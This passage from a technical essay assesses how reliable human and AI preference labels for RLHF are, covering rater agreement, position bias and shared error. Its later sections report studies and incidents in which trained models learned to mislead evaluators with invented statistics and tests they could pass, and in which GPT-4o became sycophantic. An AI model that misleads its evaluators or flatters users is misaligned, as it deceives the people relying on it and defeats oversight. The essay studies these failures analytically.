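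The table converts these figures into reliabilities (own calculations). For raw agreement, the fourth column gives the reliability of one A-or-B label, and the last column gives the correlation between two raters' perceptions under the normal model. A weighted kappa is already a reliability, but for a graded rating rather than an A-or-B label.

| Source | Who judged, and how | Published agreement | Reliability of one label | Correlation between perceptions |
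|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired labelers; usually one per pair, plus a shared pool | 72% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers; indifferent cases left out | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers, from a team of about 40 | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate group, not screened | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
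| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers against crowd workers; no ties | about 63% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | One of 16 crowd workers against a majority of three; no ties | 66% | 0.23–0.32 | 0.36–0.48 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | 58 labelers; ties allowed | 63% with ties, 81% without | 0.42, if ties become guesses | 0.61 |
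| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers; one overall question | 61.7% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* | Subject experts | 73% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| *RMB* | Students; helpfulness only | 70% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| *Llama 2* | Three per pair; ties allowed | AC2 of 0.37–0.55 | not convertible | not convertible |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four per pair; ties allowed | weighted kappa 0.27 | 0.27 (graded) | – |
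| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Three to five per pair; no ties | weighted kappa 0.49 raw, 0.88 filtered | 0.49 (graded, raw) | – |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five per pair; no ties | weighted kappa 0.89 filtered | not inferable | not inferable |

Two studies on related tasks give similar results. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated AI-written interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence, and the reliability of one person's rating was between 0.49 and 0.55. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, two annotators agreed on 831 items and disagreed on 406 (67% agreement). The organizers calculated that each annotator was right 78% of the time, allowing for position bias and assuming that all items were equally hard. Under the normal model, which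 lets difficulty vary, the same agreement rate implies an accuracy of about 75% (own calculation).

### The same person, asked again

Asking the same person twice leaves out differences in taste between people and shows how erratic each rater is.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one such test. Participants compared pairs of answers, written by recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on facts about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). If they had originally called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) if they had called it "slightly better".

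Nearly a third of the participants' choices did not hold for three days, even though nobody is better placed to say which answer they would rather receive. Some of those changes may have been mild, since a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The sample is also small, with 75 judgments from only ten people. The margin of error on the 68.0% would be about 11 points even if the judgments were independent, which they are not. Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones, as expected, but the difference could be chance (own calculation). The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and used only the strong ones to test their models.

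In PRISM, a dataset of people's 0–100 scores for chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had happened to score two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart. They emphasize a higher figure, that the median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their own cases. The two numbers can both be right if a few people contributed many consistent pairs, but then many individual rates must rest on very few pairs, so the 20% is safer to quote. It cannot be compared directly with the 68.0%, since a person who scores an answer 60 one day and 80 the next may prefer it to the alternative both times.

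### Does a strong preference predict another rater's choice?

If strong preferences are more repeatable, developers could give them more weight. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether they are, using HelpSteer3. They withheld one rater's judgment of a pair and, where the remaining raters all favoured the same response, measured how often the withheld rater agreed. When the remaining raters' average preference strength was between 1 ("slightly better") and 1.5, the withheld rater agreed in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. When it was higher, the withheld rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

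Most of this follows from the filter. HelpSteer3 keeps three ratings per pair, and they can span no more than two points. If two raters gave +2 and +2, or +1 and +3, a third rating on the other side of zero would have led to the pair's removal. A dissenting vote can survive only when the other two raters both said "slightly better". This matches the audit, where all 118 dissenting votes came from pairs in which two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other (own calculation). Khorasani and colleagues point out that their result depends on the remaining raters agreeing and does not mean universal agreement in the dataset. But the 100% would have appeared even if strength carried no information.

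The older summarization work, where labelers marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, provides better evidence. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Together with the small retest, this suggests that preference strength carries some information, though nobody has yet measured how much on unfiltered data.

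### How much of the disagreement is error?

Zhang and colleagues argue that when raters disagree, usually none of them is wrong, whereas the calculations so far have treated disagreement as a sign of error. They studied pairs where raters favoured different responses, excluding those with only ties or slight preferences. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then identified possible causes of each disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts were a cause in 20% and 22% of the disputed pairs, respectively. A user who writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" might want a description in the first person or a working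 command prompt. Mistakes in the responses, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that individual preferences influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

Disagreement among raters matters for training because a majority vote hides it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. Where raters agreed, the model gave the preferred response a 79% chance of winning. Where most raters had called a tie, it still gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%.

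*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found both clear mistakes and differences in taste in human preference labels. It compared the labels in Anthropic's published dataset with the scores of eight strong reward models. For 7% of the labels, all eight models gave a higher score to the response the labeler had not chosen, and for another 19%, no more than three models scored the labeler's choice higher. Three people then relabeled a sample. When they also rejected a label that all eight models had scored against, it was a clear error in 64% of cases. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the labeler preferred the suggestion to ask the dog over the suggestion of a dog bed and toys. When the three people disagreed among themselves, only 2% of cases were clear errors. Nearly all the rest came from subjective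 questions or from different ideas of what counts as helpful and how helpful a response needs to be.

The argument that most disagreement is error starts from a gap in that evidence. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can attribute almost any disagreement to taste without showing that the raters' tastes are stable. Someone who wants short answers should choose the short answer again next week, but the memory experiment suggests that people often choose differently the second time. A decisive study would have several people judge the same pairs twice, some time apart. The memory experiment could not do this because each pair was built around one participant's life.

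Disagreement also shrinks when people reconsider their choices. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Conformity could explain some of that, but much of the original disagreement must have been about things one person had missed. The labelers for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* saw GPT-4's verdict whenever it differed from their own. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases but were willing to change their vote in only 34%. So in about 40% of these cases they kept their own choice even though they thought the opposite one was reasonable, as one would expect when two responses are close or the choice is a matter of taste.

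When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one person's label with the majority of three, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If labelers were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest, agreement would have stayed at 72%. It would have reached 78% if all pairs were equally hard and 75% under the normal model (own calculation). Much of the disagreement therefore averages out, at least on summaries, although this comparison doesn't show whether labelers who disagree are careless or have unusual tastes.

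Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that some answers reflect neither a taste nor a misjudgment. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and made one up to be cooperative. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 44 such shifts and judged that 25 (57%) involved content that offered no basis for a preference. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% is not an estimate for preference labels in general.

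Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 0–100 scale. When they removed the raters who were most inconsistent across similar prompts, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness.

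Another possible explanation is that removing inconsistent raters simply leaves the severe ones, since someone who gives nearly every dangerous prompt the maximum score of 100 will look consistent. In that case, the 18.6% measures how much the verdict depends on who is asked, not how many verdicts were wrong. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. In the summarization project, leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help.

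Scores on a scale also exaggerate how unreliable preference labels are, because those labels only need to get the order right. The PluriHarms analysis included four pairs of similar prompts in which one was plainly more harmful. People rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher only 7.9% of the time. For prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

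A stable difference in taste between raters is useful information for a developer building an assistant that adapts to each user, but it counts as error for one building a single model to please people on average. In the second case, one rater's fondness for bullet points is a random departure from the average and cancels out over many raters, as a careless mistake would, provided that the raters resemble the users. Developers still use most preference data to train single models of this kind, so the reliabilities in the table are the relevant ones even if Zhang and colleagues are right about what causes the disagreement.

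### A range to work with

When paid raters choose the more helpful of two responses and no disputed pairs are removed, raw agreement is between 63% and 77% in most of the evidence. A single label's reliability is therefore about 0.25 to 0.55, with 0.45 as a reasonable central value. The corresponding correlation between raters' perceptions is 0.40 to 0.75, with a central value of about 0.65. Under the normal model, 17% to 28% of labels go against what raters in general would choose, and the best single estimate is about 20% (own calculations).

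The upper end of the range applies to projects with close supervision and clear differences between responses. The central value comes mostly from studies from 2020 to 2024, which often compared responses of very unequal quality. For closely matched responses from current models, a reliability of 0.3 to 0.45 seems more realistic. The raw HelpSteer2-Preference ratings support this range: their graded reliability of 0.49 corresponds to about 66% agreement on direction and a reliability of 0.33 for the A-or-B label (own calculation). The 68.0% self-agreement also supports it. For judgments of harm, the results vary too much to give a central value, with raw agreement of 66.5% in one project and 86% in another.

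All of this applies to a single label per pair, which is what the summarization project usually collected. If one label has a reliability of 0.45, the average of three independent labels has a reliability of 0.71 (own calculation).

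## How reliable are preference labels from AI judges?

An AI judge is a language model used to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. It is fast and cheap enough to label more pairs than most teams of people could. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label 261,874 pairs of Chinese responses.

Researchers use "reliability" for four different measurements of an AI judge: how often it repeats its verdict when asked again, how often it keeps that verdict when the responses are in the opposite order, how often it agrees with a different judge, and how often it agrees with people. In most recent studies, a judge set to minimize randomness repeats its verdict on about 97% of pairs and keeps it on about 90% when the order changes. Two judges agree on roughly 70% to 95% of pairs. A judge agrees with people on roughly 75% to 87%, and only this measurement shows whether the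 labels track human preferences.

### The same judge, asked again

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 17 judges three to five times on two benchmarks. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human labels, and JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On average, a single run matched the judge's majority verdict 96.9% of the time on MT-Bench and 95.0% on JudgeBench. People in the memory experiment repeated only 68% of their choices after three days.

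AI judges' verdicts can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0, perhaps because of rounding and how providers batch requests. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges changed some verdicts between ten identical runs, although the same model won the overall comparison every time. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of closely matched responses 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. About half the pairs accounted for nearly all the instability. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, which may have caused some of these changes.

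*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports much lower consistency on MT-Bench. Its most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, with an alpha of 0.56. Norman and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.99 from a small Qwen 3 model with both written reasoning and randomness turned off. Settings like these probably explain much of the gap.

A repeat test cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes every time. It also keeps the instructions fixed. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

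Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found that two AI judges gave highly repeatable scores with low accuracy. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 short answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times using one rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28, and Qwen's at 0.34. LLaMA scored answers 23 points higher than people did on average. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics.

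Noise in the human scores cannot explain these low correlations. Two people's scores correlated at 0.97 on average, and the average of all nine people's scores had a reliability of 0.996. People agreed far more than in other studies of text ratings, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly wrong. Both judges are weak by 2026 standards, so their correlations are a poor guide to how well current judges would do.

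### The same pair, in the opposite order

Swapping the order of the two responses shows whether a judge favours one position. In Norman and colleagues' tests, judges changed their verdict after a swap on 9.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17.3% of JudgeBench pairs on average. The rate varied widely between judges, and the table shows five of them.

| Judge | Alpha across repeats, MT-Bench | Verdict changes after swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changes after swap, JudgeBench | Matches people, MT-Bench (no ties) | Picks correct answer, JudgeBench |
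|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 81.0% | 64.5% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench and also the most sensitive to the order of the responses. A judge that always favours the first response will choose the same one each time the order is the same, but will choose the other when the two are swapped.

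Order effects have almost disappeared from the newest general-purpose models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested 15 judges on 439 pairs, sending the original prompts twice to subtract changes that occur even without a swap. Swapping the order hardly affected the five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it did affect all eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much, so developers who switch to them to save money may reintroduce order effects.

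An AI judge that changes its verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped is often close to guessing. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges picked the correct JudgeBench answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed. A developer who tests both orders can therefore treat changed verdicts as ties.

The way software reads the judge's verdict also affects the result. Some programs save money by looking only at which answer the model's first word favours. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs where the judge did not begin with a verdict. When the two answers were swapped, 89.7% of verdicts read from the first word changed, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. In seven of ten conditions, measured accuracy moved by less than one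 percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

### Two different judges

Comparing two judges also exposes the quirks of each model, though not the mistakes they share.

Jin and colleagues checked their labels on 300 randomly chosen pairs. Three doctoral students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of the pairs, while six AI judges agreed with one another on 90% to 96%. The averages are 78% and 93% (own calculation). A judge and a student agreed on 74% to 90%, depending mostly on the student. The researchers conclude that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences.

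Part of the gap between 78% and 93% comes from the procedure. Each AI label averaged scores on four criteria with the two answers shown in both orders, which removes much of the random error, while each student gave a single verdict and could declare a tie. The students were also computer scientists judging answers from 724 university subjects. The answers came from 65 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs were probably easy to judge.

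Judges agreed less in other studies. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 close pairs (76%, kappa 0.51). In *MindTailor* (2026), which compares emotional support messages, pairs of judges agreed 66–76% of the time with ties included and 82–91% without them.

Judges that often agree with one another may still disagree with people. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, with a choice of A, B or a tie. Eight judges agreed with one another on 73% of items, but their majority vote matched human labels only about half the time. Tiwari's two judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other. If their errors had been independent, the expected correlation, given how well each judge correlated with people, would have been only about 0.09 (own calculation).

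### An AI judge against people

On MT-Bench, the 21 AI judges tested by Norman and colleagues matched the human label on 79–85% of comparisons, excluding those that people had called ties. Human labelers agree with each other on 81% when neither calls a tie. The judges' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was much lower, at 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the researchers' explanation for the difference, accounts for only part of it. Correcting 85% for chance gives a kappa of 0.70 if there are two equally common answers and 0.78 if there are three (own calculation). The rest of the difference probably comes from ties, which the match rate leaves out and kappa seems to include.

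MT-Bench barely separates strong judges from weak ones. In the table, judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench varies by only four points, while their accuracy on JudgeBench varies by 32. Noise in the human labels would shrink differences between judges by only about a fifth (own calculation). Most of the contrast between the benchmarks must have another cause, such as the difference between identifying a correct answer and predicting which answer people will like.

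Smaller studies give similar figures. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge matched the majority of three people on 81.3% of 400 pairs of dementia-care conversations. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which had 100 samples, GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether responses broke specific rules, an easier question to settle. The judge agreed with individual people in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and people agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons.

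An AI judge that is reliable on average can still be far off on one comparison. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, used an AI judge to score generated images from 0 to 2. The judge scored images made from a reference description 0.24 points higher than images made from the generator's own reasoning. Two people who rated images for 40 of the prompts found a difference of only 0.03.

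The same agreement figure can mean different things on different tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text discusses taxes. For each study, the three researchers and 13 language models coded the same 100 texts from the same written instructions. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and the models' alpha with them was 0.29 to 0.44.

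Texts that were hard for people were also hard for the models. In the more reliable studies, the models matched one researcher 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. Rewriting one task's unclear instructions raised the researchers' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models to between 0.54 and 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between people and AI comes from ambiguous texts or instructions, so not all of it should be counted as AI error. Their human benchmark may be low, because the three researchers did no practice round. The tasks are also all classification, where clearer instructions can resolve more disagreement than they can in matters of taste.

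### Can the judge replace a person?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human labelers. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have labeled.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the rest. Suppose three people choose between A and B. The first two choose A, the third chooses B, and the judge chooses A. When the test leaves out the third person, the judge matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the judge wins. When it leaves out the first person, the judge and that person each match one of the remaining two, so the result is a draw, which counts for both.

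For each person, this gives two shares: the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They check significance with a paired t-test and correct for testing several people at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

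The allowance lets a judge pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Draws also inflate the judge's share. If two people agree on 66% of pairs, a judge that tossed a coin would still do at least as well as one of them on 67% (own calculation). The same caution applies to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where an AI judge did at least as well as the person left out in 84.1% of comparisons, but people agreed on only 56% of judgments about which argument was more persuasive.

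Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two chatbots' conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of its 120 items but did not significantly beat any of the three experts. This is weak evidence against the judge, because most items had only two labels. Leaving one expert out therefore usually left a single expert to compare against, and experts agreed with each other on only 66% of items.

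### Correcting for noise in the human labels

The kind of adjustment that Qu and colleagues made for their experts' mistakes also works for an AI judge. Let h be the probability that a person's label is right and j the probability that the judge's is. "Right" again means the response that comparable people in general would favour. If their errors are independent, the judge and the person agree with probability

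M = j·h + (1 − j)·(1 − h).

When all pairs are equally hard, h follows from A, the agreement between two people, and solving for j gives

j = ½ + (M − ½) / √(2A − 1).

In Jin and colleagues' data, the students agreed with one another on 78.4% of pairs on average, so each was right about 87.7% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the three students on 78.9%, 88.6% and 83.6% of pairs, which averages 83.7%. The formula gives

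j = 0.5 + 0.337 / 0.754 = 0.947.

GPT-4 disagreed with a student on 16% of pairs, but only about 5% of its labels were wrong. The estimated error rate is almost the same, 5%, under the normal model, in which some pairs are harder than others (own calculations, which ignore ties).

When agreement is measured with alpha or kappa, the equivalent correction is to divide it by the square root of the human labels' reliability. In Nakamura and colleagues' studies, the corrected agreement is 0.60 to 0.82 for the tasks on which people agreed more and 0.55 to 0.83 for the others (own calculation, treating alpha as a correlation). The models were therefore about equally accurate on both groups of tasks, and their lower agreement with people on the second group came mainly from noisier human labels.

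Dividing a judge's agreement with humans by the agreement between humans overstates the judge's reliability. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.59 between GPT-5.5 and the majority of human annotators, divides it by the kappa of 0.72 between individual annotators, and concludes that the judge reached 82% of the human ceiling. But a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.85 with one annotator, and a higher one with the majority. GPT-5.5 therefore reached between 59% and 69% of the highest possible agreement with the majority (own calculation).

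All these corrections assume that the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the human labels. Under that assumption, GPT-4 would be wrong on about 5% of the pairs that a student got wrong, the same rate as on any other pair. If it were wrong on a quarter of them, the observed agreement would imply an overall error rate of about 10%, twice the corrected estimate (own calculation). Their errors could overlap like this if GPT-4 and the students both liked long answers more than people in general do.

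## What errors does agreement fail to detect?

Agreement between raters, human or AI, cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. Finding such mistakes takes evidence from outside the group of raters.

### Splitting a score into three parts

In classical test theory, the true score includes any bias that raters have in common. For preference labels it helps to separate that bias from true quality:

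observed score = true quality + shared error + random error.

The score is again how much better a rater thinks response A is than response B. Raters share an error when they have the same bias about something that differs between the responses, such as length.

Suppose a rater's score has a variance of 1, with 0.5 from true quality, 0.2 from error shared between raters and 0.3 from random error, and that the three parts are uncorrelated. Two raters' scores have both quality and shared error in common, so the reliability of one rater's score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Validity is the score's correlation with true quality, and its square, the share of variance that comes from quality, is only 0.5.

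Averaging k raters divides the variance of the random error by k but leaves the shared error unchanged. Reliability rises towards 1, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, but squared validity never exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. The last column shows how often the better response gets the higher average score, assuming all three parts are normally distributed (own calculations).

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Squared validity | Better response chosen |
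|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 | 82% |

Suppose instead that there is no shared error and quality accounts for the full 0.7. Raters would agree as often as before, on about 75% of pairs, but a single rater would now be right on 82% of pairs and an unlimited panel would be right on all of them. One rater without the shared error is therefore about as accurate as an unlimited panel with it. A developer cannot tell from the raters' labels alone which situation applies.

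An outside measure of true quality can separate the two. If shared error is uncorrelated with quality, its share of the variance is

shared error = reliability − validity².

### Length, lists and agreement with the user

Labels alone rarely show whether people overrate a feature, because a longer or better organized answer may really be better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured people's preferences for some features in 2,500 pairs from a popular training set for reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

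The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. People's choices correlated slightly negatively with the added feature, averaging −0.12 across the five features. A strong reward model's choices correlated positively, at +0.36. Reward models and AI judges went against the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

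A reward model can overrate a feature that people don't overrate, just as it can learn from correct labels that longer is always better. Lists were an exception in the study, because people liked the added lists nearly as much as the reward models did. That preference is an error only if the lists don't help the reader. All four reward models had learned from the same data collection, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

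The evidence on flattery is mixed. In Anthropic's published preference data, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes such patterns partly to annotators who lack the knowledge or resources to judge whether an answer is correct. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues added flattery to answers, people chose the flattering version only about 50% of the time, while AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The added flattery was blatant, such as "your insightful question", and the people judging it were not the ones being flattered. Raters probably find it harder to resist quiet agreement with their own beliefs.

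A small shared preference for agreeing with users can have a large effect after optimization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimization increases agreement with users' false beliefs if the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average. If half of a policy's responses agreed with a false belief, and the reward model scored these half a standard deviation higher on average, best-of-16 would choose an agreeing response 71% of the time and best-of-1,000 would choose one 84% of the time (own calculation, assuming normal scores with equal spread). If the policy almost never agreed with false beliefs, optimization would have few agreeing responses to amplify.

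### Wrong answers that people believe

Some wrong answers convince most people who check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such answers more common. They used two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare human approval with correctness.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its benchmark tests, of which there were 34 on average.

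The programming task allows a rough version of the three-part split. The students' judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other but at only 0.49 with actual correctness. If all their errors had been random, the correlation with correctness would have been √0.63, or 0.79. Taken at face value, the figures mean that 24% of the variance in one judgment came from correctness, 39% from shared error and 37% from random error (own calculation, only approximate for yes-or-no judgments). Limited testing could explain why so much of the error was shared. In a pilot study, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs, so they would have missed many of the same bugs.

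Wen and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning. For questions, they used either a reward model built for the task or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programs, they imitated the students by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Training raised human approval in all three cases but barely changed correctness. The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

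| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random mistakes on a question with two options can raise evaluators' error rate only to about 50%, so a rate of 58.5% requires something that misleads many of them in the same direction. The trained models invented statistics and quotations, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they were not trying less hard.

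When the researchers also trained models on actual correctness, correctness improved and the rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the cause.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The code cut each story so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models received none of the story. Neither the policy nor the reward model could do much about correctness, so only persuasiveness was left to improve. When the three researchers repeated the training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

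They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not retest the task-specific reward model or repeat the human study.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many companies cut long inputs during training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. People do face that situation, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice. The question-answering results are therefore good evidence that people believe persuasive arguments when they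 have three minutes to check them, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such arguments.

The programming results are more reliable. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The students' shared error in judging programs also doesn't depend on whether the training setup was realistic.

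### The GPT-4o update

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a case of shared error in a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses, as well as changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This explanation is more cautious than Lambert's, in which the ratings outweighed the rest of the reward.

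Users liked the model in an A/B test before its release. Such a test compares two versions of a product using thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and usage patterns. If users overrate agreeable responses, the test has the same bias as the training reward, so the good result provided little independent confirmation. None of OpenAI's other release evaluations measured sycophancy.

The expert testers who felt something was off had instead spent time talking to the model. Even some testers were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from users' ratings.

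### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

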